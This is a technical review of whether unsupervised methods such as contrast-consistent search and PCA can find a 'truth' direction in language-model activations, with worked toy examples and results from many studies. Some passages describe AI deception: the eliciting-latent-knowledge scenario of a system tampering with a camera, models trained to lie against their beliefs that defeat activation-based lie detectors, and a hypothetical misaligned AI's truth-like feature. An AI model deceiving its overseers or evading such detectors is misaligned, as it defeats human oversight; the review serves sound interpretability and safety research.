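# What unsupervised separability of activations can and cannot show about a model's concepts

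## From separable activations to the claim that a model has a concept

As a large language model processes text to predict what comes next, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which researchers can record. When they feed a model many short factual statements, some true and some false, the activations often fall into two groups that closely match truth and falsehood. Methods that don't use the true/false labels can find the same split. Since 2022, some researchers have taken such splits as evidence that models represent truth internally. Others have disputed this, mostly by pointing to other properties that would produce the same two groups. They disagree about how far such a split supports the claim that a model has a concept of truth.

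### Activations, directions and probes

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a series of processing steps called layers. Each layer moves information from earlier tokens to later ones and transforms the result, so the numbers at a statement's final full stop can carry information about the whole statement. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, work mainly with a 32-layer model that holds 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. Each activation in that model is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

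Two dimensions are enough to explain the methods, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses a two-dimensional drawing. The numbers here are invented.

| Statement | Truth value | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (2, 1) |
| Cairo is in Egypt | true | (3, 0) |
| Lima is in Peru | true | (2, −1) |
| Paris is in Peru | false | (−2, 1) |
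| Cairo is in France | false | (−3, 0) |
| Lima is in Egypt | false | (−2, −1) |

A direction is a line through this space, and projecting a point onto it gives one score. Along the horizontal direction, the score is the point's first number. The six points are separable along this direction because a threshold at zero puts every true statement on one side and every false one on the other.

A linear probe turns such a score into a probability, usually p = σ(w · (h − μ)), where h is the activation, μ is the average of all activations, w is the direction, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With w = (1, 0), "Paris is in France" gets a probability of 0.88 and "Paris is in Peru" gets 0.12. Researchers normally fit w to labelled examples without changing the model. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses that a linear probe is a narrow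 test, since it may fail only because the information is there in a form no straight line can recover.

The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores above a random false one, with ties counting half. On the horizontal direction, the true statement scores higher in all nine pairings in the table, so the AUROC is 1. The vertical direction has an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance. If "Lima is in Egypt" had scored 2.5 on the horizontal axis, it would have outscored two of the three true statements, and the AUROC would have dropped to 7/9, or 0.78. An AUROC of 0 means that every false statement outscores every true one.

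Two other methods need no labels. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the points vary most. Here that direction is horizontal, with a variance of 5.7, compared with 0.7 for the vertical. K-means with two groups starts from two provisional centres, assigns each point to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. On this table, it puts the three true statements in one group and the three false ones in the other.

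Real activations can look much like this. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) plotted statements such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" along the top two principal components of activations from LLaMA-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, and the true statements were visibly separate from the false ones. They built the datasets to vary little except in truth, which helps PCA find it. When they took activations from the last word instead of the closing punctuation, the top components sometimes captured the word itself, and statements ending in "China" formed a cluster whether they were true or false.

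### Why look for truth without labels

Labels can solve this problem only when people know which statements are true, and they do not know this in the cases that matter most. A probe fitted to human labels may also learn what people believe rather than what is true.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out both difficulties with a story about a vault. An AI system guards a diamond, and a prediction model forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan. Some plans tamper with the camera, so the forecast shows the diamond in place even though it is gone. The prediction model must in some sense contain the fact of the tampering, because it predicted the picture correctly. Suppose the builders train an extra component, a "reporter", to answer questions about the vault, using cases simple enough for people to label with confidence. Two different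 reporters would pass this training. A "direct translator" converts what the prediction model has computed into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would conclude. They agree on every case that people can label correctly, but differ on sophisticated tampering, which is what the builders wanted the reporter for. If the labellers make a mistake, the human simulator fits the labels better, because it reproduces the mistake.

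Training on human text can teach a language model to repeat common misconceptions, and training on human ratings can reward errors that raters fail to notice. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses neither labels nor the model's answers. It looks for a probe that gives either a statement or its opposite a probability near 1, and the other a probability near 0.

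Searching without labels removes the labeller's beliefs from the search, but it also removes the only thing that directed the search towards truth, so something else has to direct it. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) concluded from their experiments that existing unsupervised methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations.

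### Five claims between a split and a concept

"The model has a concept of truth" packs together several claims of rising strength.

1. **Separation.** On this dataset, a simple rule splits the activations into groups that match true and false.
2. **Encoding.** The activations encode the separated property, and the same rule reads it from new examples of the same kind.
3. **Truth.** That property is truth and not something that goes along with it.
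4. **Generality.** The pattern holds across topics, wordings and contexts.
5. **Use.** The model's later computation depends on it.

Separation can come from luck. If three of six statements are true, there are ten ways to divide the six into two groups of three, so an arbitrary division of this kind has a one in ten chance of matching truth exactly. The problem is worse when the search uses labels, because for almost any six points in 4,096 dimensions, some direction will separate them under any labelling, even one made by tossing coins. Testing on statements not used in the search exposes both kinds of chance separation.

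Suppose the horizontal rule passes that test, and "Rome is in Italy" lands at 2.5. The activations then encode something, but not necessarily truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest that it could be "close association", since Paris is more closely associated with France than with Peru. Adding "not" separates association from truth. "Paris is not in Peru" is true but lands on the left because the association is weak, while "Paris is not in France" is false but lands on the right. AUROC on the negated statements is then 0. Poulis and colleagues observed nearly this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on plain city statements were almost perfect from layer 4 on, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated city statements was about 0. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe also worked well on negated statements. The near-perfect scores in the early layers therefore came from a property that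 matched truth only in statements without "not".

Controls of this sort rule out rival explanations one at a time. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests whether wording alone could explain the truth directions of Marks and Tegmark. A classifier given only short word sequences, trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations, reached an accuracy of 0.49, while the published activation probes reached 0.97. That is good evidence against the wording explanation, but it doesn't show whether the directions track what is true or what is widely believed, a limitation Marks and Tegmark concede for their own data. Herrmann and Levinstein explain that these are hard to separate because a usable test set has to consist of settled, unambiguous facts, and for such facts truth coincides with being easy to verify online, accepted by scientists, and believed by most Westerners.

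A direction that separates true from false statements in one domain may not do so in another. If statements about numbers, such as "72 is larger than 61", separated along the vertical axis of the example, the model would encode truth about both cities and numbers, but the horizontal probe would still score 0.5 on the numbers. A change of context can make a probe fail as badly as a change of topic. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a "factuality" direction in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, using yes/no questions with no preceding conversation. The direction cleanly separated right from wrong answers to held-out questions. After a short exchange announcing that today was "opposite day", the two groups swapped sides along that direction.

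That reversal may mean that the direction fails to generalize, or that it always tracked the answer the situation called for rather than truth. Lampinen and colleagues took the second possibility seriously and refitted the direction with opposite-day examples in the training data. They then replayed role-play conversations to the model, one about its own consciousness and one about chakras. Along the new direction, answers to general science questions stayed roughly in place, but answers to questions on the conversation's topic reversed again. The claims about truth and generality are distinct in principle, but a single experiment often bears on both and may not show which has failed.

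Even if a pattern held everywhere, the model might not use it. If the next layer of the toy model reads only the vertical coordinate, setting every horizontal coordinate to zero will not change the output, even though a probe could decode the information there. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, calls it "less obvious" what one can infer from a successful probe, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) notes that later layers may be unable to use information that a probe can decode.

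To test whether a model uses a direction, a researcher has to change the activations along it and measure the effect on the output. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2 a false translation statement, asked for a verdict of TRUE or FALSE, and shifted the statement's activations along a probe's direction by the amount that would raise an average false statement's probe score to that of an average true one. They measured how far the verdict moved on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the confidence that true statements receive. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction fitted by logistic regression to city statements and their negations scored 0.33. The direction from the average false activation to the average true one, computed from the same data, scored 0.85. The two probes classified the translation statements about equally well, so a probe's accuracy is weak evidence that the model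 uses its direction.

An effect on the output also doesn't establish that a direction represents truth, because a direction can change the model's verdict while representing something else. Marks and Tegmark computed one direction from text with likely and unlikely endings, which contained no true or false statements. It scored 0.70 for its effect on the verdict, although probes trained on that text classify truth badly on several datasets. They suspect the score is due to the close correlation between truth and likelihood in the translation statements (r = 0.95).

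### What an unlabelled split leaves open

K-means set to find two groups will return two groups even if the data has no natural division. Given the numbers 1 to 6, it will return {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, though the gap between 3 and 4 is no wider than the others. Splitting activations at zero on the top principal component has the same problem. Any finding therefore has to come from how well the groups match a property on data the method has not seen, not from the existence of two groups.

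The property that PCA and k-means pick out depends on what varies most in the activations. Suppose we write each of the six statements once in English and once in French, and the language shifts the activation ten units up or down. Truth is still as separable along the horizontal axis as before, but both methods now separate the statements by language. Using that split to classify the statements as true or false would be right half the time. Marks and Tegmark found a similar case in the smallest LLaMA-2 model, where comparisons of numbers clustered by surface features such as the presence of the token "eighty".

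An unlabelled split also doesn't indicate which side is "true", so someone has to decide. Burns and colleagues score a test set under both namings and keep the higher accuracy, which can never be less than 50%. On small samples, this considerably inflates the accuracy of random guesses. A random division of the six statements into threes averages 70%. On 400 balanced test examples, the size of most of their test sets, random guesses would average about 52%, so the inflation is slight. The greater danger is in choosing again for every test set, because a probe that completely reverses on negated statements would then appear to be perfect on them.

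In principle, logic can determine which group to call "true" without labels. Burns and colleagues point out that if two statements fall in different groups, one of them is false, so their conjunction must be false too. For example, if "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Peru" fall in different groups, the group that contains "Paris is in France and Paris is in Peru" is the false one. This method requires the model to represent conjunctions in the same way as simple statements, and it assumes that the groups track truth. Any consistent speaker who accepts one statement and rejects the other will also reject their conjunction, so a split that followed this speaker's opinions would pass the same check.

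### True, treated as true, called true

That speaker reveals an ambiguity in the word "true" in these experiments. A statement may be true in the world, the model may treat it as true, meaning its computation proceeds as if it were, or a narrator or character in the text may call it true. "Lima is in Egypt" is false in the world, and a well-trained model presumably treats it as false. In a story whose hero believes it, the hero would call it true.

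Tracking such opinions can help a language model predict text, because people with conflicting beliefs wrote the text it learns from. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) argues that models can, in a narrow sense, model the beliefs and aims behind an utterance. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, found direct evidence of belief representations in Mistral-7B-Instruct. In one of their stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a co-worker swaps it for almond milk while she is not looking. "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" is then true in the story but false according to Noor. Zhu and colleagues trained linear probes on the outputs of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Some probes predicted whether a statement was true in the story, and others predicted whether it was true according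 to the character. Probes on many heads could predict what was true in the story. Most probes for the character's belief did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. Some heads encoded both.

Zhu and colleagues also found signs that the model uses this information. Pushing the activations along a direction for "the character believes it, and it is false" raised the model's accuracy on questions about mistaken characters from 0.33 to 0.66, while a random direction left it at 0.33. The same push lowered accuracy on questions about characters who were right from 0.95 to 0.85. They describe the reading of what is true in the story as the model's own belief, but this goes beyond the labels, which record only what the story makes true.

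Another problem is that the model's own estimate of whether a statement is true can be wrong. A probe that read this estimate perfectly would score below 100% against the facts wherever the model was mistaken, and a perfect score on questions the model gets wrong would be reason to doubt that the probe reads the estimate. Marks and Tegmark avoid this problem by choosing statements whose truth value their models very probably know. On such data, truth and the model's estimate coincide, so the probe's score can't show which of the two it reads. Farquhar and colleagues see no well-defined procedure for labelling what a model knows, as opposed to what people think it knows.

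One way around this is to build models whose hidden beliefs the experimenter can check independently. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained thirteen models to assert the opposite of what they believe, and used their written reasoning to verify those beliefs. When a prompt told the model to lie, activation-based lie detectors improved steadily with model capability. Their performance dropped sharply on the thirteen trained models, and Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

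## Contrast-consistent search: finding true and false without labels

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), developed by Burns and colleagues, looks for a direction in a model's activations along which the answers "Yes" and "No" to the same question take opposite values. It does this without labels. The two answers cannot both be right if the question is clear-cut, so a feature that tracks truth should show this pattern. Burns and colleagues argued that few other features in a language model are likely to do so. Their 2022 results, on models published between 2019 and 2021, are the strongest case for concluding from unlabelled activations that a model represents truth.

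### How the method works

CCS starts from contrast pairs. For example, a researcher can write a prompt that contains the review "I loved this movie." and the question of whether its sentiment is positive or negative, then complete it once with "positive" and once with "negative". The two texts differ only in their last word, and exactly one of them is true, but the researcher doesn't need to know which. Any question with two mutually exclusive answers yields such a pair. For news articles, which have four possible topics, Burns and colleagues offered the correct topic and a random wrong one as "choice 1" and "choice 2", in random order. Building those pairs required labels, but the search itself did not use them.

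The researcher runs the model on each text and records the activation at the last token, usually in the last layer. The two activations in a pair differ because the last word differs and because one text is true and the other false. To remove the effect of the word, CCS averages the activations of all texts that end in "positive" and subtracts that average from each of those activations, then does the same for "negative".

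Suppose that, along some direction, the ending "positive" adds 10 to a text's score, while being true adds 1 and being false subtracts 1. A favourable review then scores 11 with "positive" and −1 with "negative", and an unfavourable one scores 9 and 1. With equal numbers of each review, the average is 10 for "positive" and 0 for "negative". Subtracting each ending's average leaves 1 and −1 for the favourable review and −1 and 1 for the unfavourable one, so only truth still separates the texts.

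The subtraction removes the effect of the last word here because that effect is the same every time. An early critique, *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, describes a feature on which the subtraction would fail. The feature equals 1 for texts ending in "Yes" and −1 for texts ending in "No", but with some of the values flipped. If 10% are flipped, the averages are 0.8 and −0.8. After subtraction, 90% of the "Yes" texts score 0.2 and 90% of the "No" texts score −0.2, so the sign still identifies the last word in 90% of texts. Burns replied by email that in practice the method seemed to work rather than to find such features. High accuracy supports that reply, because a probe that detects only the last word is right half the time on a balanced dataset, but CCS accuracy close to 50% does not.

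CCS next fits a linear probe that turns each text's activation, after subtraction, into a probability p(x). For a pair with members x⁺ and x⁻, it minimizes the sum of two losses:

consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The confidence loss is zero when at least one of them is 0. Burns and colleagues compare the confidence loss to the law of excluded middle, by which every statement is either true or false.

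| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

A useless probe can minimize either loss alone. Always outputting 0.5 gives zero consistency loss, and always outputting 0 gives zero confidence loss. When the two losses are added, a probe with constant output p has a loss of (2p − 1)² + p², which reaches its minimum of 0.20 at p = 0.4. To get a lower average loss, a probe has to give different outputs to the two members of at least some pairs. The training procedure minimizes the average loss over all pairs from ten random starting points and keeps the run with the lowest final loss.

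To answer a new question, the researcher builds its contrast pair and averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), since both estimate the probability that the first answer is right. If p(x⁺) is 0.9 and p(x⁻) is 0.2, the average of 0.9 and 0.8 is 0.85, so the prediction is the first answer.

### Deciding which group is true

A probe that gives 0.2 to the true member of a pair and 0.9 to the false one has the same loss as a probe that swaps these values, so the loss doesn't determine which side means "true". Burns and colleagues used the test labels to decide, but proposed using conjunctions instead. Joining a statement from one of the probe's two groups to a statement from the other with "and" must produce a false statement, because one of the two is false. Joining them with "or" must produce a true statement, which offers a second check.

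They described this only in principle. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang (2023), in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, later used conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised. *CCS on compound sentences* gives an idea of how accurate such a check could be. It used Llama 3 70B and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. CCS probes fitted to single answers were 76% accurate on single answers, 75% on two answers joined by "and", and 61% on two joined by "or". Probes fitted with labels were about 97% accurate on all three.

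An accuracy of 75% could be enough to determine the sign, because the sign is a single choice between two options. If the probe's errors were independent, about two-thirds of the conjunctions would indicate the right sign, and a majority vote over a few hundred would almost certainly be correct. The vote would fail if the probe reversed on compound statements, much as probes in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reverse on negated ones. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025), a software package for this kind of probing, instead avoids the ambiguity with Platt scaling, a rescaling of a classifier's output that researchers normally fit to labelled examples.

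### Accuracy on ten datasets

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. The tasks included judging the sentiment of reviews, naming the topic of an article, deciding whether one sentence implies another, choosing the ending of a story and answering questions about everyday physics. They drew 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), with equal numbers of each answer, and used 60% to fit the probe and 40% to test it. They phrased each task in about nine ways and averaged over the phrasings.

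The researchers compared CCS with the models' own zero-shot answers and with a probe fitted to labels. A zero-shot answer is whichever of the two options the model finds more probable, with no worked examples in the prompt. Models often favour one option regardless of the question, so the researchers calibrated these answers by moving the threshold until each option was chosen half the time, which raised accuracy by about five points. RoBERTa and DeBERTa do not answer questions in this way, so the researchers first trained both to judge whether one sentence implies another, then converted those judgements into answers. They used the labelled probe, a logistic regression on the same activations, as a ceiling for CCS's accuracy.

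| Model | Calibrated zero-shot (%) | CCS (%) | Labelled probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Mean of these five | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |

CCS beat the zero-shot answers by four points on average. This average leaves out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test examples. The accuracy of CCS also varied less with the phrasing of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for the zero-shot answers.

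The average lead depends heavily on T5, where CCS gained 12.7 points. Over the other four models, the lead is just under two points. Burns and colleagues put the standard error of their averages at no more than 0.8 points, so the four-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of examples. The standard error does not account for the choice of models and datasets. The comparison also slightly favours CCS, because on each test set CCS is scored with whichever of its two groups, when called "true", gives the higher accuracy, an advantage the zero-shot answers do not have. *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge* adds that a prompt asking for careful, correct answers might have raised the zero-shot figure.

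Without labels, CCS found directions that matched the correct answers far more often than chance, on most of the models and across very different tasks. This main result supports the claim that the activations encode something closely related to correctness, whether or not CCS beats the model's own answers. The results also show that the search is unreliable. In GPT-J, a labelled probe reached 78.1% on activations from which CCS got only 61.7%, so CCS missed a good direction that was available. GPT-J is the only one of the six models built like today's chat models, which predict each token from the tokens before it. Bashkansky and colleagues set out to explain the poor performance on such models, and reported improving it.

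The accuracy of CCS also varies widely between datasets, which an average over them doesn't show. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) ran CCS on Llama-2-7B with 30 random starting points per dataset. At the token that carries the answer, mean accuracy was 99–100% on three sets of simple statements, such as which city is in which country. It was 93% on Amazon product reviews and 87% on film reviews, but 59% on a test of cause and effect and 54% on RTE, a test of whether one sentence implies another. On SNLI, another test of that kind, the mean was 71% with a standard deviation of 14 points, so the direction CCS found depended on where it started.

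A low score can mean that the search failed or that there was nothing to find. Burns and colleagues note that CCS can work only if the model can evaluate whether the text is true and actually does so while processing it. A probe trained with labels can help distinguish these cases. If it succeeds where CCS fails, as in GPT-J, the information was in the activations and the search missed it.

### Whether CCS only repeats the model's answers

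CCS might only recover the answer the model was about to give. Burns and colleagues tested this by prompting the model to give worse answers. Language models tend to imitate the text they are given, so the researchers put a series of absurd questions and answers before each prompt, including one that said the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

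In UnifiedQA, the CCS probe detects something that the model's answers do not fully reflect. It is much less clear whether the model "knew" the truth while stating a falsehood. A prefix with correct answers had a similar effect to the misleading one, so the prompts may have hurt accuracy because they were unlike the text the model was trained on. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity, but they also examined which words UnifiedQA ranked as most probable after a film review. Without the misleading prefix, these were "positive" and "negative". With it, the top words were unrelated to the question, and many were numbers like those in the prefix. Burns and colleagues take this as some evidence that the model was imitating false text. It fits distraction at least as well, since a model imitating false answers would favour the wrong label and score below 50%.

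The prefix also had little effect on the other models. Zero-shot accuracy fell by 2.8 points in T5 and rose by 3.2 in GPT-J, so most of the experiment did not test whether CCS stays accurate when a model's answers are misled. *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge* concludes that CCS either withstood a rare failure or was not really tested.

The result also depends on which UnifiedQA activations CCS uses. The model's encoder processes the question, and its decoder writes the answer. The result above used encoder activations. With decoder activations, the same prefix lowered CCS's accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a drop as for the zero-shot answers. The loss of accuracy therefore arose between processing the question and writing the answer, and CCS avoided it by using activations from the earlier stage.

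Even a cleaner version of this test would not show whether the probe detects the model's estimate of what is true or its estimate of what a typical person would say. Nonsense about the moon gives the model no reason to change either estimate about a film review, so a probe for either would keep its accuracy. Distinguishing them would require some test questions that most people get wrong and the model gets right. Burns and colleagues also say that they did not test CCS on models that lie.

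Two further experiments tested whether CCS only recovers the answer the model is about to give. In T5 and UnifiedQA, CCS worked better in the middle layers than in the last. If it only recovered the coming answer, it should work best in the last layer, which leads directly to the output. The researchers also applied CCS to a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in blanks. They gave it Amazon reviews with no blanks, put the word "positive" or "negative" before each review, and took the activation at the end. There is little reason to expect the model's output at that position to contain a verdict on the review. CCS still reached 93.7% accuracy, against 71.6% for answers derived from the output.

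This result is the clearest evidence that CCS does not need informative outputs, though it comes from one model on one easy task. CCS can succeed on this task if the activations encode only whether the stated sentiment matches the review. The sentence is true when the two match, but a model could represent that match without representing anything shared by true statements on other subjects, such as "cats are mammals" and "22 + 59 = 81".

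### Transfer between datasets

Burns and colleagues checked whether the probe had learned something specific to its own dataset by fitting it on each dataset and testing it on all the others, including ones with different answer words. A probe that had learned only that "Yes" is usually right would not transfer to datasets whose answers are "positive" and "negative". For most datasets, accuracy after transfer was close to that of probes fitted and tested on the same data. Probes fitted on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8%, slightly above the 71.2% without transfer. The researchers concluded that models may have a representation of truth that does not depend on the task, and that CCS approximately finds it.

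The transfer between datasets is their best evidence for generality, but they weakened it by choosing the probe's sign separately for each test set, which would hide a reversal between, say, reviews and news topics. The results therefore support a shared line through activation space, but don't establish that "true" lies at the same end of it for every dataset. A stricter test would fix the sign on the first dataset and keep it for the rest. They also subtracted each new dataset's averages before applying the probe, so the transfer relied on unlabelled examples from the new task.

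The direction was often easy to find. Fitting the probe on a single contrast pair sometimes gave good accuracy, though results varied widely between datasets. The top principal component of the contrast differences reached 70.1% accuracy, nearly as high as CCS. The researchers took both findings as signs that truth is a salient feature of these models. In the experiment with few pairs, however, they fitted the probe on the phrasing with the highest zero-shot accuracy, and choosing that phrasing requires labels.

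### How many features behave like truth

Accuracy on these datasets cannot establish that CCS would find truth on questions people cannot answer. To support that claim, Burns and colleagues argue that truth is useful for many tasks, so training should lead models to represent it. They add that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values and that few other features have this property, so a search for features with it should return only a few candidates.

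Burns expected a future model with more than human knowledge to have perhaps three truth-like features, representing what a human would say, what the model itself takes to be true, and what a misaligned AI would say. Choosing among them takes very little extra information. For example, on questions too hard for any human, the feature for human opinion should stay near 50%, while the feature for the model's own view should be well above or below that. Burns guessed that the models of 2022 had only one such feature, which roughly represented what a human would say is true. If so, the experiments found a representation of human opinion, which matched the labels because people usually answer the experiments' questions correctly.

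*My reservations about discovering latent knowledge* disputes that the list would be short. Language models are good at role-play, so they may represent the views of many kinds of speaker, each of whom accepts a statement and rejects its negation. The list could then contain hundreds of candidates that disagree in overlapping ways, and the majority could be wrong. Choosing among them would be much harder than choosing among three, especially if each candidate direction is as noisy as those CCS found in 2022.

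The disagreement is about which properties negation consistency excludes. It rules out any property that both members of a pair share, such as the question's topic or language, but not one that switches when the answer switches, such as a speaker's opinion. Schouten and Bloem argue more generally that every two-valued feature should have this consistency on pairs whose members differ in that feature. Farquhar and colleagues go further and prove that arbitrary features can satisfy the conditions CCS imposes.

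In practice, models might still represent only a few truth-like features strongly enough for a search to find them, but recent evidence suggests otherwise. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), every method tested lost accuracy when the data contained a highly salient feature other than truth.

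## What the consistency loss selects

Burns and colleagues compared CCS with two methods that don't use its loss, and both came within about a point of its 71.2% average. One was PCA on the contrast differences. The other was bimodal salience search, which looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight, well-separated groups, and it averaged 70.2%. CCS was built on the idea that few properties besides truth satisfy its loss. If the loss singles out truth, methods without it should find worse directions. PCA beat CCS by 3.6 points on RoBERTa and trailed it by just over three on T5 and UnifiedQA. The only large gap between PCA and CCS was on T0, which the averages leave out. There PCA reached 65.3%, CCS 77.6% and bimodal salience search 79.0%.

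Methods without the consistency loss are nearly as accurate as methods with it. This could be because consistency hardly matters, or because the contrast pairs already supply most of it. A short calculation favours the second explanation.

### How PCA rewards consistency

Take a direction of length one, and let a and b be the scores of a pair's two members along it. Both average zero over the dataset, because CCS subtracts each group's average. The variance of the contrast difference, which PCA maximizes, is then

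mean of (a − b)² = mean of (a² + b²) + mean of (−2ab)

The first part measures confidence because it is large when scores lie far from zero. The second part is positive when the two members of a pair tend to have opposite scores, and the research group EleutherAI interprets it as encouraging negation consistency. Three invented directions, each with four pairs, show how the parts trade off.

| Direction | Scores (a, b) of the four pairs | Confidence part | Consistency part | Variance of difference |
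|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B | (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, 1), (−1, −1) | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| C | (2, 2), (2, −2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Direction A gives the two members of every pair opposite scores, as a truth direction should. Direction B behaves like the topic of the question, which both members share, so it drops out completely. Direction C has scores twice as large as A's, but the members take opposite scores in only half the pairs. PCA picks C because its larger scores outweigh its inconsistency. The CCS loss favours A, because increasing the probe's weights along A pushes one output in each pair towards 0 and the other towards 1, and the loss approaches zero. Increasing them along C would still leave half the pairs with two equal outputs.

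Schouten and Bloem found cases like C in Llama-2-7B. On activations from the full stop that ends a statement, PCA scored 56% on number comparisons, 51% on city statements and 53% on Amazon reviews, while the median CCS run scored 92%, 98% and 93%. The information was present in a lower-ranked component. The fourth reached 94% on comparisons, and the second reached 97% on cities and 92% on reviews. At the token that carries the answer, PCA and CCS had the same accuracy on all three datasets. PCA therefore matches CCS only where the correct answer is already the largest difference between the members of a pair.

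Farquhar and colleagues compared the predictions of CCS and PCA question by question. Two independent methods that are each 80% accurate would agree on 68% of questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). CCS and PCA agreed more often than independence predicts in every case. Farquhar and colleagues take this as a sign that the consistency condition does little, because they think PCA ignores consistency entirely, but an earlier calculation shows that it doesn't. Any two methods would also agree more often than independence predicts if they succeeded on the same easy questions and failed on the same hard ones. The agreement better supports the weaker conclusion that the exact form of the loss makes little difference once the contrast pairs exist.

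*Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) reaches the same conclusion. It first points out that a CCS prediction depends only on the contrast difference. The averaged prediction exceeds 0.5 exactly when p(x⁺) is greater than p(x⁻), which happens exactly when w · (x⁺ − x⁻) is positive. Outputs of 0.51 and 0.49 therefore give the same answer as outputs of 0.99 and 0.01. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, the probe's outputs for UnifiedQA's decoder clustered around 0.5, yet 97.8% of its answers were right. Its outputs for the encoder were far more confident, but 52.3% of its answers were right. These outputs are hard to interpret as the model's probability that a statement is true.

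Fry and colleagues then replaced the CCS loss with a simpler one that has an adjustable setting λ between 0 and 1. In terms of the two parts above, their loss is

(2λ − 1) × confidence part − consistency part

At λ = 0, minimizing the loss is the same as PCA. At λ = 0.5, only the consistency part counts. Near λ = 1, large scores increase the loss unless the members of each pair have almost exactly opposite scores. The λ that best reproduced CCS's directions was 0.9 or higher for every model and dataset. Its directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.63 with those of CCS, where 1 means the same direction and random directions scored about 0.02. Separate runs of CCS had a similarity of 0.78 with each other, while PCA's directions had a similarity of 0.17 with those of CCS.

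The consistency loss favours different directions from PCA, but not reliably better ones. Across five datasets and three models, CCS averaged 71.1% accuracy and PCA 73.1%. The new loss averaged 75.6% when Fry and colleagues used labels to tune λ for accuracy. Whether CCS or PCA did better varied by dataset and model. On news topics in DeBERTa, CCS scored 50.0% and PCA 82.5%, while on Amazon reviews in UnifiedQA's decoder, CCS scored 94.0% and PCA 76.8%.

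High accuracy does not determine a direction either. On film reviews in DeBERTa, CCS scored 95.5% and PCA 95.0%, so the two agreed on at least 90% of the reviews, but the cosine similarity of their directions was about 0.06. A direction can have large components along which the activations barely vary, and these components greatly affect the direction but hardly affect any score. Fry and colleagues attribute the success of CCS to the contrast pairs.

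### Why the confidence term matters more

Schouten and Bloem tested whether the consistency term contributes most to the accuracy of CCS, as the method's name suggests. They trained probes with one term of the loss at a time, on five datasets where CCS does well. The table gives the mean accuracy over 30 random starting points.

| Dataset | Both terms (%) | Confidence only (%) | Consistency only (%) |
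|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100 | 100 | 66 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 96 | 64 |
| Cities and countries | 99 | 98 | 70 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 |
| Film reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 |

Using the confidence term alone gives results close to those of the full loss on four of the five datasets. In the original version of CCS, a probe could satisfy this term by giving every text the same output. Schouten and Bloem's probe has no constant offset, and the activations average zero, so its scores must fall on both sides of zero. To give confident outputs, the probe therefore has to divide the texts into two groups.

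Burns and colleagues introduced the confidence term to stop the probe from outputting 0.5 for every input. If that were its only effect, the consistency term should be sufficient once this solution is blocked in another way. Schouten and Bloem tried fixing the length of the probe's weights, removing directions along which the training data do not vary, and doing both, but accuracy stayed between 58% and 77%.

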